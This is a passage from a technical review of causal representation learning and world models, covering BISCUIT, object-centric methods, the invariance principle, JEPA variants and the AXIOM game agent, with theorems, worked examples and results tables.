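The robot must push the two balls in distinct patterns. If the robot always pushed both balls or neither, only the first and last rows would occur. Then a would have two expected values and b only one, so the rotated model would also fit. The rotated model would also fit if the robot always pushed exactly one ball, because only the middle rows would occur. Lippe and colleagues therefore require that no variable's on–off pattern is the same as another's or the exact opposite of another's, whatever the previous state.

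Their proof also has to exclude models that use on–off variables but assign them to the wrong actions. Suppose a learned model's first variable switches on when the robot pushes exactly one ball, and its second when the robot pushes ball 2. For each true variable, let r be its probability density with a push divided by its density without one, and let q be the same ratio for each learned variable. Comparing each kind of push with no push gives

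- ball 1 only: r₁ = q₁
- ball 2 only: r₂ = q₁q₂
- both balls: r₁r₂ = q₂.

The change of variables stretches space by the same factor in every case, so the factor cancels. Substituting the second equation into the third gives r₁q₁ = 1, and the first equation then gives r₁² = 1. The ratio is therefore 1 everywhere, which would mean pushing ball 1 has no effect.

With more variables, the full theorem also requires the effects of interactions to vary enough. An interaction can meet this condition by changing the shape of a variable's distribution, for example by making it wider. Shifting a Gaussian is not enough by itself, but it works if the size of the shift depends on the previous state in a different way for each variable. When interactions do not depend on the previous state, as few as ⌊log₂K⌋ + 2 actions can give K variables distinct interaction patterns. For 18 variables, that is 6 actions,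 compared with 37 conditions for an earlier method that needs 2K + 1.

### Results in robot and household simulations

BISCUIT is a network that predicts the next latent variables from the previous ones and the action. For each latent variable, a small network computes an on–off value, and the action can affect that variable only through this value. For complex images, Lippe and colleagues first train an ordinary autoencoder and then learn an invertible transformation of its latent variables into causal ones.

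They tested this version in two simulators. In CausalWorld, a robot with three fingers touches a cube, and the causal variables include the cube's motion, the colours of the fingertips and the friction of several surfaces, which is represented by colour. In iTHOR, an agent acts on objects in a kitchen with 18 causal variables, such as the position of a plate and whether the microwave is on.

In the table, "match" is the average R² between each true variable and its learned partner, ideally 1. "Leakage" is the average of each true variable's highest R² with any other learned variable, ideally 0. The three comparison methods also use the agent's actions.

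| Method | CausalWorld: match | CausalWorld: leakage | iTHOR: match | iTHOR: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISCUIT | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| iVAE | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| LEAP | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The kitchen gives a fairer comparison than CausalWorld, where the other methods scored low partly because they could not reconstruct the robot's fingers or the cube. In the kitchen, they reconstructed the images mostly well but still mixed the causal variables together.

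The kitchen data also gave BISCUIT a strong hint about location, because each action was the position of a pixel on the object that the agent acted on, as if a user had clicked on it. BISCUIT still had to learn which clicks affected which variables. Most of its remaining leakage was between the egg and the plate, which cannot occupy the same place and which the agent cannot hold at the same time.

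Lippe and colleagues also combined learned variables from different images. They took the latent variables for a lit stove from one image and used them to replace the stove variables of another, which showed a raw egg in the pan. The decoder drew a raw egg on a lit stove, which never occurs in the simulator because the egg cooks as soon as the stove turns on.

The assumption of two mechanisms does not hold exactly in CausalWorld, because the effect of a collision depends on the finger's speed and direction. BISCUIT still separated the cube from the other variables. Its learned on–off variable for the cube roughly tracked the collisions, though it often switched on one frame early.

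The mechanism sparsity method in the table uses a related constraint. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and extended the theory in 2024. They assume that each variable depends on only a few earlier variables or actions, and train the network to use as few arrows as possible in its causal graph. In their example, an agent controls a robot that stands near a tree. If one learned variable is the robot's position and another is the sum of the robot's and the tree's positions, the action affects both. Representing the tree's position separately removes the arrow from the action to the second variable. But sparsity in the actions' effects alone would still allow the robot's variable to include the tree's position, because the action would still affect only that variable. The 2024 theory predicts which mixtures remain for a given graph and, like BISCUIT, assumes there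 are no causal effects within a time step.

### A real optical system

These results all come from simulated data. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested related methods on a physical device with known causes. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The researchers set five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A network trained with labels could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the information needed.

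None of the three methods tested, each from a different family, recovered the inputs consistently. One of them learns from separate sets of images, each collected under an intervention on a different input. Its mean correlation coefficient was 0.285 on 60,000 images from the tunnel and 0.891 on images of the same settings from a simple simulator. The main difference was that the tunnel images contained noise from the flickering light source and the camera, while the simulator always gives the same image for the same inputs. The method's theory can allow for some added noise, but its implementation assumes none.

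Another method compares different kinds of measurement of the same scene. It failed to separate the two filters' angles, even when one of its inputs included a sensor reading that tracked one angle almost perfectly.

Gamella and colleagues did not test BISCUIT or Brehmer's model, so these failures do not directly show that either would fail. But the theorems for both assume that the causal variables determine the image exactly, which was not true in the tunnel. The researchers themselves also chose the causal relationships between the inputs, so the experiment tested assumptions about how causes produce images, not about causal graphs.

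### Sharing interventions across objects

Learning causal variables from interventions takes more interventions as the number of objects grows, because each property of each object needs its own. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) shows that slots can reduce the number needed.

One method trains an encoder on pairs of images in which one property of one object has changed by a fixed amount. For k objects with d properties each, a standard encoder outputs a list of kd numbers, and the theorem behind the method requires kd independent kinds of change. With four balls that each have a horizontal position, a vertical position and a colour, k = 4 and d = 3, so the encoder needs 12 kinds of change, three for each ball.

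The object-wise encoder first divides the image into slots. The same small network p then converts each slot into three numbers. Because all the slots share this network, what it learns from moving the red ball to the right also applies to the horizontal positions of the other three balls. Three kinds of change are therefore enough for all four balls. This only works if all the objects have the same kinds of property, because a network trained on the heights of balls would learn nothing about the angle of a door.

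Identical objects cause a different problem, which more data cannot solve. As with additive decoders, the image does not determine which ball each entry in the encoder's list describes.

An encoder also cannot keep the order consistent by following each ball as it moves. Suppose four identical balls sit at the corners of a square, and the square slowly turns by 90 degrees. The final image is the same as the first, so the encoder must give the same list for both. But each ball has moved to the next corner, so the encoder must suddenly reassign the entries at some point during the turn. Standard networks are poor at learning such jumps. If the order changes between the two images of a pair, the training method can no longer identify which ball moved.

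Mansouri and colleagues treat the slots as a set without an order and add a matching step. If sᵢ is a slot from the first image, s′ⱼ is a slot from the second and δ is the change, the training loss includes

min over i and j of ‖p(s′ⱼ) − (p(sᵢ) + δ)‖².

The model therefore tries every pair of slots and uses the pair that the change explains best. In the main experiments, the model used one fixed value for the size of every change because it was not given the true sizes. The table shows the mean correlation coefficient for scenes with four objects, where the model had to recover position and colour.

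| Method | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Object-wise encoder trained on changes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Slots trained only to reconstruct images | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Standard encoder, each object marked by a unique shape | 0.99 | – |
| Standard encoder, unmarked objects | 0.24 | – |

The standard encoder worked as well as the object-wise one when unique shapes gave the objects a fixed order, so its failure on unmarked objects came from the missing order, not a weak network. It scored 0.24 on unmarked objects, close to the limit of 1/k, or 0.25, that Mansouri and colleagues give for indistinguishable objects.

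The second row shows how much training on changes helped. Its learned variables are the main directions of variation in ordinary slots. These already scored 0.90 on flat shapes, probably because the data set varied each property independently. Training on changes made a larger difference in the 3D scenes.

The saving in data was greater than the theory predicts. In scenes with four flat objects that varied in position, colour and shape, the object-wise model came close to perfect recovery with 100 training samples. The standard encoder needed about 100 times as many, even when the objects were marked, whereas the theorem predicts only a fourfold difference in the number of changes needed. The object-wise model may also have done better for other reasons, such as a shared network being easier to train or the slot model's earlier training in reconstructing images. All the scenes were synthetic,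 with two to four objects on plain backgrounds.

### Whether the variables have to be causal

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that methods for recovering causal variables often identify them through invariance rather than causal assumptions. Invariance means that some property of the latent variables stays the same across different observations, which the paper calls a symmetry of the data.

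In the lamp example, intervening on the lamp leaves the switch setting unchanged. Suppose an encoder must output a number that is the same for the images before and after the intervention and contains all the information about the setting. The number cannot also depend on the lamp's brightness, because it would then differ between the two images. This argument does not require the switch to affect the lamp, or anyone to intervene. It would work equally well with two photographs that happened to share a switch setting.

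Yao and colleagues prove a general version. A group of latent variables is identifiable, up to mixing within the group, if the encoder keeps all the information about the group and preserves the known invariance. The invariance must also break whenever a learned variable depends on anything outside the group. The invariant property can be an exact value, a probability distribution or the way variables change over time. They show that 30 earlier results follow from this theorem. They classify Brehmer's image pairs as a method that uses equal values, and BISCUIT as one that uses unchanged dynamics.

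They tested the argument with a change that makes no causal sense. Their simulated system had three variables in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃. They replaced z₂ with random values but kept z₃ following the old values of z₂. In the lamp example, this would mean setting the lamp to a new brightness while the shadow still responds to the old one. The distributions of z₁ and z₃ did not change, and they trained the encoder to keep the distribution of part of its representation unchanged too. That part predicted z₁ with an R² of 0.86 and z₃ with 0.87, but z₂ with only 0.07.

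This is good evidence that the method does not need real interventions, but the test used only one simple system. The method recovered z₁ and z₃ only as a group, so the two could still be mixed together. It did not recover z₂. Yao and colleagues prove that variables without any invariance are not identifiable in general.

They also applied the idea to real videos of ants. Biologists wanted to know whether exposure to a chemical changed how often the ants groomed each other. They trained a classifier on labelled frames and penalised differences in its error between experiments. With a well-chosen penalty, the bias in the estimated effect of the chemical fell from 100% of the true effect to 20%. Enforcing an invariance can therefore be useful on real data, but the labels specified what the classifier should detect, and the test did not measure whether it had recovered any latent variables.

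Yao and colleagues note that learning the graph, as opposed to the variables, still often requires interventions or other causal assumptions. For example, knowing that a switch setting and a shadow are separate variables is not enough to tell whether the switch affects the shadow.

If they are right, the data must supply the comparisons that identify the variables, and the architecture mainly determines how well a network can use those comparisons. It must preserve the relevant information and keep the latent variables separate enough that some can stay the same while others change. Sharing a network across objects, as Mansouri and colleagues do, reduces the number of different changes the data must contain. A causal layer can also help choose between variables that fit the same comparison. In Brehmer's experiments, the model with independent latents used the same image pairs and inferred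 which variable had changed just as accurately, but only the model with causal structure reliably recovered the variable itself.

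## World models: object masking compared with unstructured prediction

Most of the models described so far learn by reconstructing images. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, instead learns by predicting representations. An encoder turns a video frame into a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses it to predict the representation of a later frame or of a hidden part of the same frame. Training reduces the distance between the predicted representation and the one the encoder computes. The representations can therefore leave out details such as the grain of a table, which a model that predicts pixels would have to reproduce.

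Without a decoder, the encoder can output zero for every frame, which makes the predictor always right but the representation useless. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to train the encoder beforehand and keep it fixed. Another is to add a term to the training objective that makes representations vary from image to image. Neither remedy determines what the individual numbers in the representation stand for.

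### Hiding an object from the predictor

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, combine a JEPA with object slots. They want to stop the predictor from relying only on each object's own past, which is enough to predict a ball that rolls freely but not one that is about to be hit. Their solution is to hide the past of some objects during training:

1. A fixed encoder turns each frame into slots of 128 numbers. The main version uses VideoSAUR, which applies Slot Attention to DINOv2 features and tries to keep each object in the same slot over time.
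2. The training program picks one or more objects at random and replaces their slots with placeholders in every past frame except the first. Each placeholder contains the time and a transformed copy of the object's first slot. Without that copy, the predictor could not tell which object was missing, because slots have no fixed order.
3. A Transformer receives the visible slots, the placeholders and any actions. It predicts the hidden slots and all the slots in future frames.
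4. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted slots and the encoder's slots.

After training, the predictor sees the whole past and predicts only the future.

The first test used CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding solids with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without one of the objects. The world model extended each video by 32 frames, and a separate network learned to answer the questions from the resulting slots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two slot encoders.

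| Encoder | Objects hidden in training | All questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 0 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| VideoSAUR | 2 | 84.6 | 50.3 |
| VideoSAUR | 4 | 89.4 | 68.8 |
| SAVi | 0 | 77.3 | 41.1 |
| SAVi | 2 | 83.9 | 60.2 |
| SAVi | 4 | 73.3 | 34.1 |

Hiding objects helped a lot, but the best number to hide depended on the encoder. With SAVi, an older slot model for video, hiding four objects was worse than hiding none. Nam and colleagues also compared their model with OCVP-Seq, whose architecture separates each object's own motion from its interactions. Using the same SAVi slots, OCVP-Seq answered 56.1% of counterfactual questions correctly when it was trained to redraw the images and 43.0% when it was not. Nam and colleagues' model answered 60.2% correctly when trained with two objects hidden and no redrawing, so hiding objects worked at least as well as the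 architectural constraint.

The second test was Push-T, in which a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the world model and chooses the one that should end closest to the goal. DINO-WM, which predicts all 196 DINOv2 tokens of a frame, succeeded in 91.3% of trials. Replacing the tokens with slots cut this to 60.7%. Switching to a JEPA predictor raised it to 76.0%, and also hiding one object during training raised it to 88.7%. The final model took in about 1% as many numbers as DINO-WM and planned more than eight times as fast.

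### What object masking teaches

Nam and colleagues also tested whether the hidden slots have to belong to the same object. They hid the same share of slots in two other ways, either scattered at random over objects and times or in contiguous blocks. The table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly with VideoSAUR slots.

| Share of slots hidden | Whole objects | Scattered slots | Contiguous blocks |
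|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 49.7 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| 2 in 7 | 50.3 | 65.8 | 61.7 |
| 3 in 7 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 67.2 |
| 4 in 7 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

On these questions, hiding whole objects was never the best choice, so most of the improvement seems to come from hiding slots at all, even when the predictor can fill the gaps from the same object's other frames. On Push-T, it mattered more which slots were hidden. With a quarter of the slots hidden, whole objects gave 88.7%, scattered slots 84.7% and contiguous blocks only 55.3%. With half hidden, scattered slots did slightly better than whole objects (84.0% against 82.7%). Both beat the 76.0% without masking, so these results do not show that the hidden slots have to belong to the same object.

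The word "causal" in the model's name has a limited meaning. Nam and colleagues use it for predictive links from past to future that stay stable when objects are hidden, and they say explicitly that they do not claim causal identifiability. They prove that the best predictor of a hidden object must use its influence neighbourhood, the smallest set of visible variables that contains all the available information about it. This set can include effects as well as causes. In the earlier lamp example, suppose the noise terms have variance 1 and the lamp's brightness is hidden. The best estimate of the brightness from the switch setting s and the shadow darkness d is

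0.8s + 0.4d.

The estimate uses the shadow, although the shadow is an effect of the lamp. Hiding a variable also differs from intervening on it, because hiding changes only the predictor's input.

The experiments measure question answering and planning. Nam and colleagues did not test whether the slots match the true variables or whether the learned links match a known causal graph. Masking could not have improved the slots, because the encoder was fixed. If the encoder also puts ball 1's position in ball 2's slot, the predictor can copy ball 1's masked position from there without learning anything about collisions.

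### Recovery without slots

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a recovery result for a JEPA with no slots and no restriction on how the scene produces pixels, except that the encoder must be able to undo it. The assumptions concern how the latent variables vary. Each must be an independent standard Gaussian that drifts between two frames according to

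z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains. The factor √(1 − ρ²) keeps the variance at 1.

One part of LeJEPA's training objective pulls the representations of the two frames together. The other prevents collapse by making the representations of all frames follow a standard Gaussian distribution. By the theorem, if an encoder achieves the best possible value of this objective and outputs as many numbers as there are latent variables, its representation is Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

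The proof turns distance into correlation. Each learned variable has variance 1, so the expected squared distance between its values in the two frames is 2 minus twice their correlation. The closest pairs are therefore the most strongly correlated ones. A true latent variable z has correlation ρ across the two frames. Its square, rescaled to (z² − 1)/√2 so that it has mean 0 and variance 1, has correlation only ρ². In general, any function of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ. If ρ = 0.9 and a learned variable gets half its variance from a linear part and half from a quadratic part, its correlation is

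0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855.

A purely linear variable reaches 0.9, so the optimum has no nonlinear parts. The learned variables must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, and the only linear maps that satisfy this are rotations and reflections.

The argument depends on the drift. Suppose an encoder twists the plane of two latent variables around its centre, by an angle that grows with distance from the centre. The result is still a standard Gaussian, so the second part of the objective does not exclude the twist. But the twist moves the two frames of a pair further apart, which the first part penalises.

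The objective does not rule out rotations, such as the 45-degree one that mixed brightness and width. Rotations of the two balls' four coordinates have six free parameters, fewer than the eight that remain when each ball has its own pair of learned variables. But many of these rotations mix the two balls' coordinates, so less ambiguity does not always mean that the learned variables separate the objects.

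### When the latent variables are not Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for independent latent variables whose distribution stays the same over time and whose changes include additive noise. Within this class, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the same kind of objective always gives a linear map.

The reason is that the objective favours the features that change most slowly. For a latent variable with density p that drifts in small steps, the slowest feature φ satisfies an equation of the form

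φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −λφ,

where λ is a positive constant. If φ is the latent variable itself, measured from its mean, then φ″ = 0 and φ′ = 1, which leaves (log p)′ = −λz. Integrating gives a log density that is a downward parabola, and this describes a Gaussian. For any other density, the slowest feature is an unevenly stretched version of the latent variable. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian variables are the ones that cannot be separated. LeJEPA does not separate them either, but it does undo the nonlinear generator.

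In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, a linear formula predicted the true variables from the learned ones with an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.66, and larger training batches restored it. These tests used an encoder whose design matched the generator.

Klindt and colleagues then used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process with a high ρ, R² reached 0.95. When a trained controller moved the arm towards targets instead, R² for linearly predicting the learned variables from the true angles never exceeded 0.50. Predicting the angles from the learned variables gave about 0.8 for each joint at the best interval between frames. The controlled movements broke several assumptions at once, because the angles were not Gaussian, the two joints moved at different speeds,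 and the angles had limits. The experiment cannot show which violation lowered the scores most, but it suggests that a robot exploring at random provides better training data than one pursuing goals.

Other violations had milder effects. When the encoder output fewer than eight numbers for eight true variables, it recovered about as many variables as it had outputs and largely dropped the rest. Klindt and colleagues also prove that small failures to reach the optimum cause only small departures from a rotation. For photographs, whose true variables are unknown, they tested how well a linear classifier could detect annotated factors. LeJEPA's average accuracy was 67.7%, against 58.9% for DINO, a different method trained on the same images. These results measure downstream accuracy and provide little evidence about whether LeJEPA recovered the true variables.

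### Planning in rotated coordinates

A rotation can be harmless for planning because it preserves distances. Suppose a ball has to move 3 units right and 4 units up, a distance of 5. After a 45-degree rotation, the two numbers become 4.95 and 0.71, but the distance is still 5. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the learned variables gives the same best actions at the same cost as planning with the true ones, provided that rotation does not change the costs and the model correctly predicts what actions do. In the robot arm test, straight-line plans made with the Gaussian-trained encoder did about as well as plans made with the true joint angles, while plans made with the encoder trained on controlled movements did worse.

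The guarantee does not cover a rule such as "keep ball 1 below height 2", because the rule depends on one true coordinate. After a rotation, ball 1's height is a weighted sum of several learned variables. The linear map is still useful, because a person can find the weights by fitting a linear formula to labelled examples, but the labels then identify the height, rather than the JEPA.

### Actions that separate individual variables

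Actions can remove the remaining rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) studies a JEPA whose predictor receives the action as well as the previous representation. The training objective rewards accurate prediction and a representation that is spread out as evenly as possible. The predictor must also model the next values of the learned variables as independent of one another, given the previous state and the action. As in BISCUIT, causal effects take at least one time step.

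For d latent variables, the theorem requires 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects. With the heights of two balls, that means five actions. Let q₁ be the logarithm of the probability density of ball 1's next height, given the previous state and the action, and let q₂ be the same for ball 2. Call the learned variables a and b, and write the true heights as v₁(a, b) and v₂(a, b). Comparing an action with a baseline action cancels the factor by which the change of variables stretches space. Because the predictor treats a and b separately, the mixed derivative of the comparison must be zero:

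Δq₁′ · ∂²v₁/∂a∂b + Δq₁″ · (∂v₁/∂a)(∂v₁/∂b) + Δq₂′ · ∂²v₂/∂a∂b + Δq₂″ · (∂v₂/∂a)(∂v₂/∂b) = 0.

Δ is the difference between the action and the baseline, and the primes are derivatives with respect to the ball's next height. The equation has the same form as the one for additive decoders, except that each action, rather than each pixel, supplies one equation. Comparing four actions with the baseline gives four equations in four unknowns. If the equations are independent, all four unknowns are zero, so the height of each ball depends on only one learned variable. The order of the variables remains ambiguous, and each can still be re-encoded separately.

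The condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose ball 1's next height s is Gaussian with mean m and variance σ². Then

q₁′ = −(s − m)/σ² and q₁″ = −1/σ².

If actions change only the mean, Δq₁″ is always zero. If they change only the variance, Δq₁′ is always (s − m) times Δq₁″. In either case, the four equations are not independent. A robot that pushes balls by different distances, but with the same variance in its random error, therefore fails the condition, because its actions must change both the mean and the variance of the result.

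Liu and colleagues tested their model, A-JEPA, on simulated systems. With five latent variables, its mean correlation coefficient rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven actions, so either the condition is stricter than necessary or the variables recovered with five actions are still partly mixed. Allowing actions to change only the mean or only the variance lowered recovery, as the theory predicts. Removing parts of the observation, so that it no longer determined the latent variables, lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.53. Scores were also low when prediction, one of the two parts of the objective, had less than half the weight, and they peaked when it had 51%.

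On four visual control tasks, A-JEPA recovered individual variables better than two other JEPAs, LeWM and PLDM. In one task, a nonlinear decoder could predict the true state from PLDM's representation with an R² of 0.989, but the representation's mean correlation coefficient was only 0.485. PLDM had kept almost all the information about the state but mixed the variables together.

A-JEPA also predicted accurately for two kinds of robot that were not in its training data, with an R² above 0.90 after 20 steps. This test compared the model's predictions with its own encodings of later frames, so it measured how well the learned dynamics transferred, not whether the variables were the true ones.

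Liu and colleagues criticise Causal-JEPA for relying on causal biases chosen by intuition, with no guarantee that it recovers the true causal states. They are right that it lacks this guarantee, and Nam and colleagues do not claim one. But Liu and colleagues did not test Causal-JEPA, so it remains unknown whether object masking helps or hurts recovery in practice. Their own guarantee depends on a condition on actions that, as they acknowledge, nobody can check directly in a real system because it concerns latent variables.

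### How much recovery each use needs

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that no single standard of recovery suits every world model. They say a designer should require the weakest form of recovery that still supports the intended use, and check that the model's parts fit together. For example, swapping the slots of a red and a blue block does no harm if the model also swaps which slot each action affects. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The table applies its principle to the kinds of recovery discussed above.

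| Use | What the model must recover |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next image | The whole state in any invertible coding, with dynamics and a decoder that use the same coding |
| Planning by distance to a goal | The state up to a rotation, and how actions change it |
| Acting on a particular object | A separate block for each object, in any order, with each action linked to the right block |
| Reading or setting one property | Each variable separately, and a person's knowledge of which is which |

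Even if a model recovers its variables perfectly, it also needs suitable data to predict the effect of a deliberate action. Suppose a person operates a robot and pushes the red block only when the table slopes towards the goal. If the model's state leaves out the slope, the model will learn that a push sends the block a long way. That prediction fits the recorded data but is wrong when the robot pushes the block on a level table. Kori and Russo therefore count an action-conditioned prediction as causal only under certain conditions. The main one is that the actions were random or that, given the state, no unmeasured factor influenced both the action and its result. The data must also include each action in the states where the model will be used.

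Recovering the variables does not determine the causal graph either, because passive data can leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. The chain from switch to lamp to shadow implies the same statistical independences as the reverse, from shadow to lamp to switch. But painting the shadow darker would affect the lamp only in the reversed graph. A model can therefore have the right variables and a graph that fits the data, and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

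### Adding identifiable variables to a trained model

These guarantees would be more useful if designers could add them to an existing model. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, try this with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They train the model on videos of a physical system, freeze it, and then train a small network to map its internal values for each frame to a few new variables. The small network learns through contrastive learning, using side information such as the time or the commands given to a robot. One version uses the time-contrastive method of Hyvärinen and Morioka.

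If the diffusion model's internal values preserve the whole state, they are another observation of the latent variables, and the existing theorems for nonlinear ICA apply to them. Under those theorems' assumptions, the small network recovers each variable separately.

The experiments fell short of this. The table compares the time-contrastive version with iVAE, an earlier method that also uses side information. R² measures how well a nonlinear formula predicts the true state from all the learned variables together, and MCC is the mean correlation coefficient.

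| Simulated system | Time-contrastive: R² | Time-contrastive: MCC | iVAE: R² | iVAE: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Robot arm | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Walking robot | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The learned variables contained nearly all the information about the state, but they did not match the true variables one to one. The MCC scores are close to 0.71, the score for the evenly mixed brightness and width. Sandilya and colleagues acknowledge that the method may recover mixtures when its assumptions hold only approximately. iVAE did about as well, so the results give no reason to think that the diffusion features made recovery possible. The experiment also did not test a large, general model, because the diffusion model had learned from videos of the same systems.

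The team reports perfect recovery of the causal graph for falling objects, but the task was easier than it sounds. The researchers first aligned the learned variables with the known true states, then supplied the number of causes of each variable and the fact that each depends on its own past. The method only had to choose one further cause, out of five candidates, for each of three position variables. On the walking robot, where more was left to find, the graph's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false arrows, was 0.77.

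Sandilya and colleagues also tested interventions on the walking robot. They changed its speed command in a simulator and compared the result with the prediction from the learned variables. A command to walk forwards raised the robot's speed by 0.046 after one second, while the model predicted a rise of 0.028. For a backward command, the change was −0.013 and the prediction was −0.004. The model predicted the correct direction but underestimated both effects. A model trained on the true state was more accurate for these two commands, so some of the error came from the learned representation and not just from predicting the robot's motion.

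## AXIOM: a game-playing agent with objects built in

Sandilya's team had to align its learned variables with the true states after training because the design did not fix what each variable stood for. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose designers assigned many of these meanings in advance. The agent learns simple video games from pixels and contains no neural network. It consists of four mixture models, which treat data as coming from several overlapping clusters, and the designers chose what the clusters in each model describe.

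### Following a frame through the agent

In one of the games, Impact, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each frame has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, and AXIOM represents each pixel with five numbers: two for its coordinates and three for its colour.

The slot mixture model groups these pixels into clusters, ideally one per object. Seven numbers describe the ball's cluster: two for its centre, three for its colour, and one each for its width and height. The ball's slot holds these seven numbers, two more for its velocity, and a counter that records how long the ball has been out of sight.

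In Slot Attention, the numbers in a slot have no assigned meanings, and a learned decoder turns them into a picture. AXIOM instead fixes how a slot is turned into pixels. The first two numbers are the cluster's centre, and the next three are its colour. This rules out the kind of rotation that mixed brightness with width, because mixing a slot's numbers would put the object in the wrong place or give it the wrong colour. Only the order of the slots remains undetermined, provided every object is a single patch of one colour.

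Next, the identity mixture model sorts the slots into types by colour and size. Two bricks that look the same get the same type, so whatever AXIOM learns about one also applies to the other.

The transition mixture model holds a library of motion laws, which all the objects share. Each law computes an object's next state as a linear function of its current state. Suppose a ball has height h and velocity v, and gravity reduces v by 1 in every frame. Two laws could then be:

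- free flight: h′ = h + v and v′ = v − 1
- bounce: h′ = h − v and v′ = −v.

From h = 10 and v = −2, free flight gives a height of 8 and a velocity of −3, while a bounce gives a height of 12 and a velocity of 2. Repeating the free-flight law produces a curved path, although the law is linear.

The recurrent mixture model selects the motion law. Its clusters describe contexts, such as "a ball just above the paddle". Each cluster covers an object's type, position and velocity, the type and relative position of the nearest other object, the player's action, the reward and the motion law that followed. To predict the ball's next move, AXIOM finds the clusters that match the current context and looks up the law and reward that usually went with them. Only the nearest object within a set radius counts, so AXIOM cannot represent a switch that opens a door across the screen.

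To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus a bonus for information gain, which is how much AXIOM expects to learn about contexts from that sequence. It then carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

### Adding and merging clusters

AXIOM adds objects, types, laws and contexts as data arrive, up to 32 object slots, 32 types, 500 laws and 5,000 contexts. Each mixture model scores its existing clusters by how probable they make the new data, and creates a new cluster if the best score is below a threshold. Heins and colleagues set the threshold at a constant α times the data's probability density under an empty cluster. For example, if that density is 0.01 and α is 0.1, the threshold is 0.001, so a best score of 0.0002 leads to a new cluster.

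By itself, this process would produce a separate context for almost every event. For instance, the ball leaves the screen at a slightly different place each time the player misses it. AXIOM therefore tries merging pairs of similar contexts every 500 frames. It keeps a merger if the model predicts rewards and motion laws at least as well as before on data that the model itself generates. The separate misses can then become one wide context along the bottom edge, which also predicts a penalty at places where the ball has not yet left the screen.

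Under this rule, the model may merge two contexts that really differ if the difference affects neither reward nor motion.

### Ten games, 10,000 steps each

Heins and colleagues also built the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, with help from a large language model. Its ten games have single-coloured shapes, two to five possible actions, and rewards of +1 and −1. Objects move along continuous paths and interact only occasionally, as AXIOM assumes. The tests therefore show how much correct assumptions can speed up learning, but not how often those assumptions are correct in other environments.

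The table compares AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural networks known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without predicting future frames, while DreamerV3 learns a world model. Each score is the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last three columns show a version of AXIOM that does not merge contexts, one that does not use information gain, and one with the interaction distance set by hand.

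| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No merging | No information gain | Distance set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 | 189 |
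| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 | −38 |

In the results Heins and colleagues report, AXIOM clearly outscored both baselines in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Its leads in Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs. It scored below both baselines in Cross and Drive, although they write that it does at least as well as both in every game.

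On Hunt, BBF after 100,000 steps matched the score AXIOM had reached after 10,000, while DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress. On Gold, both networks improved but levelled off below AXIOM's score.

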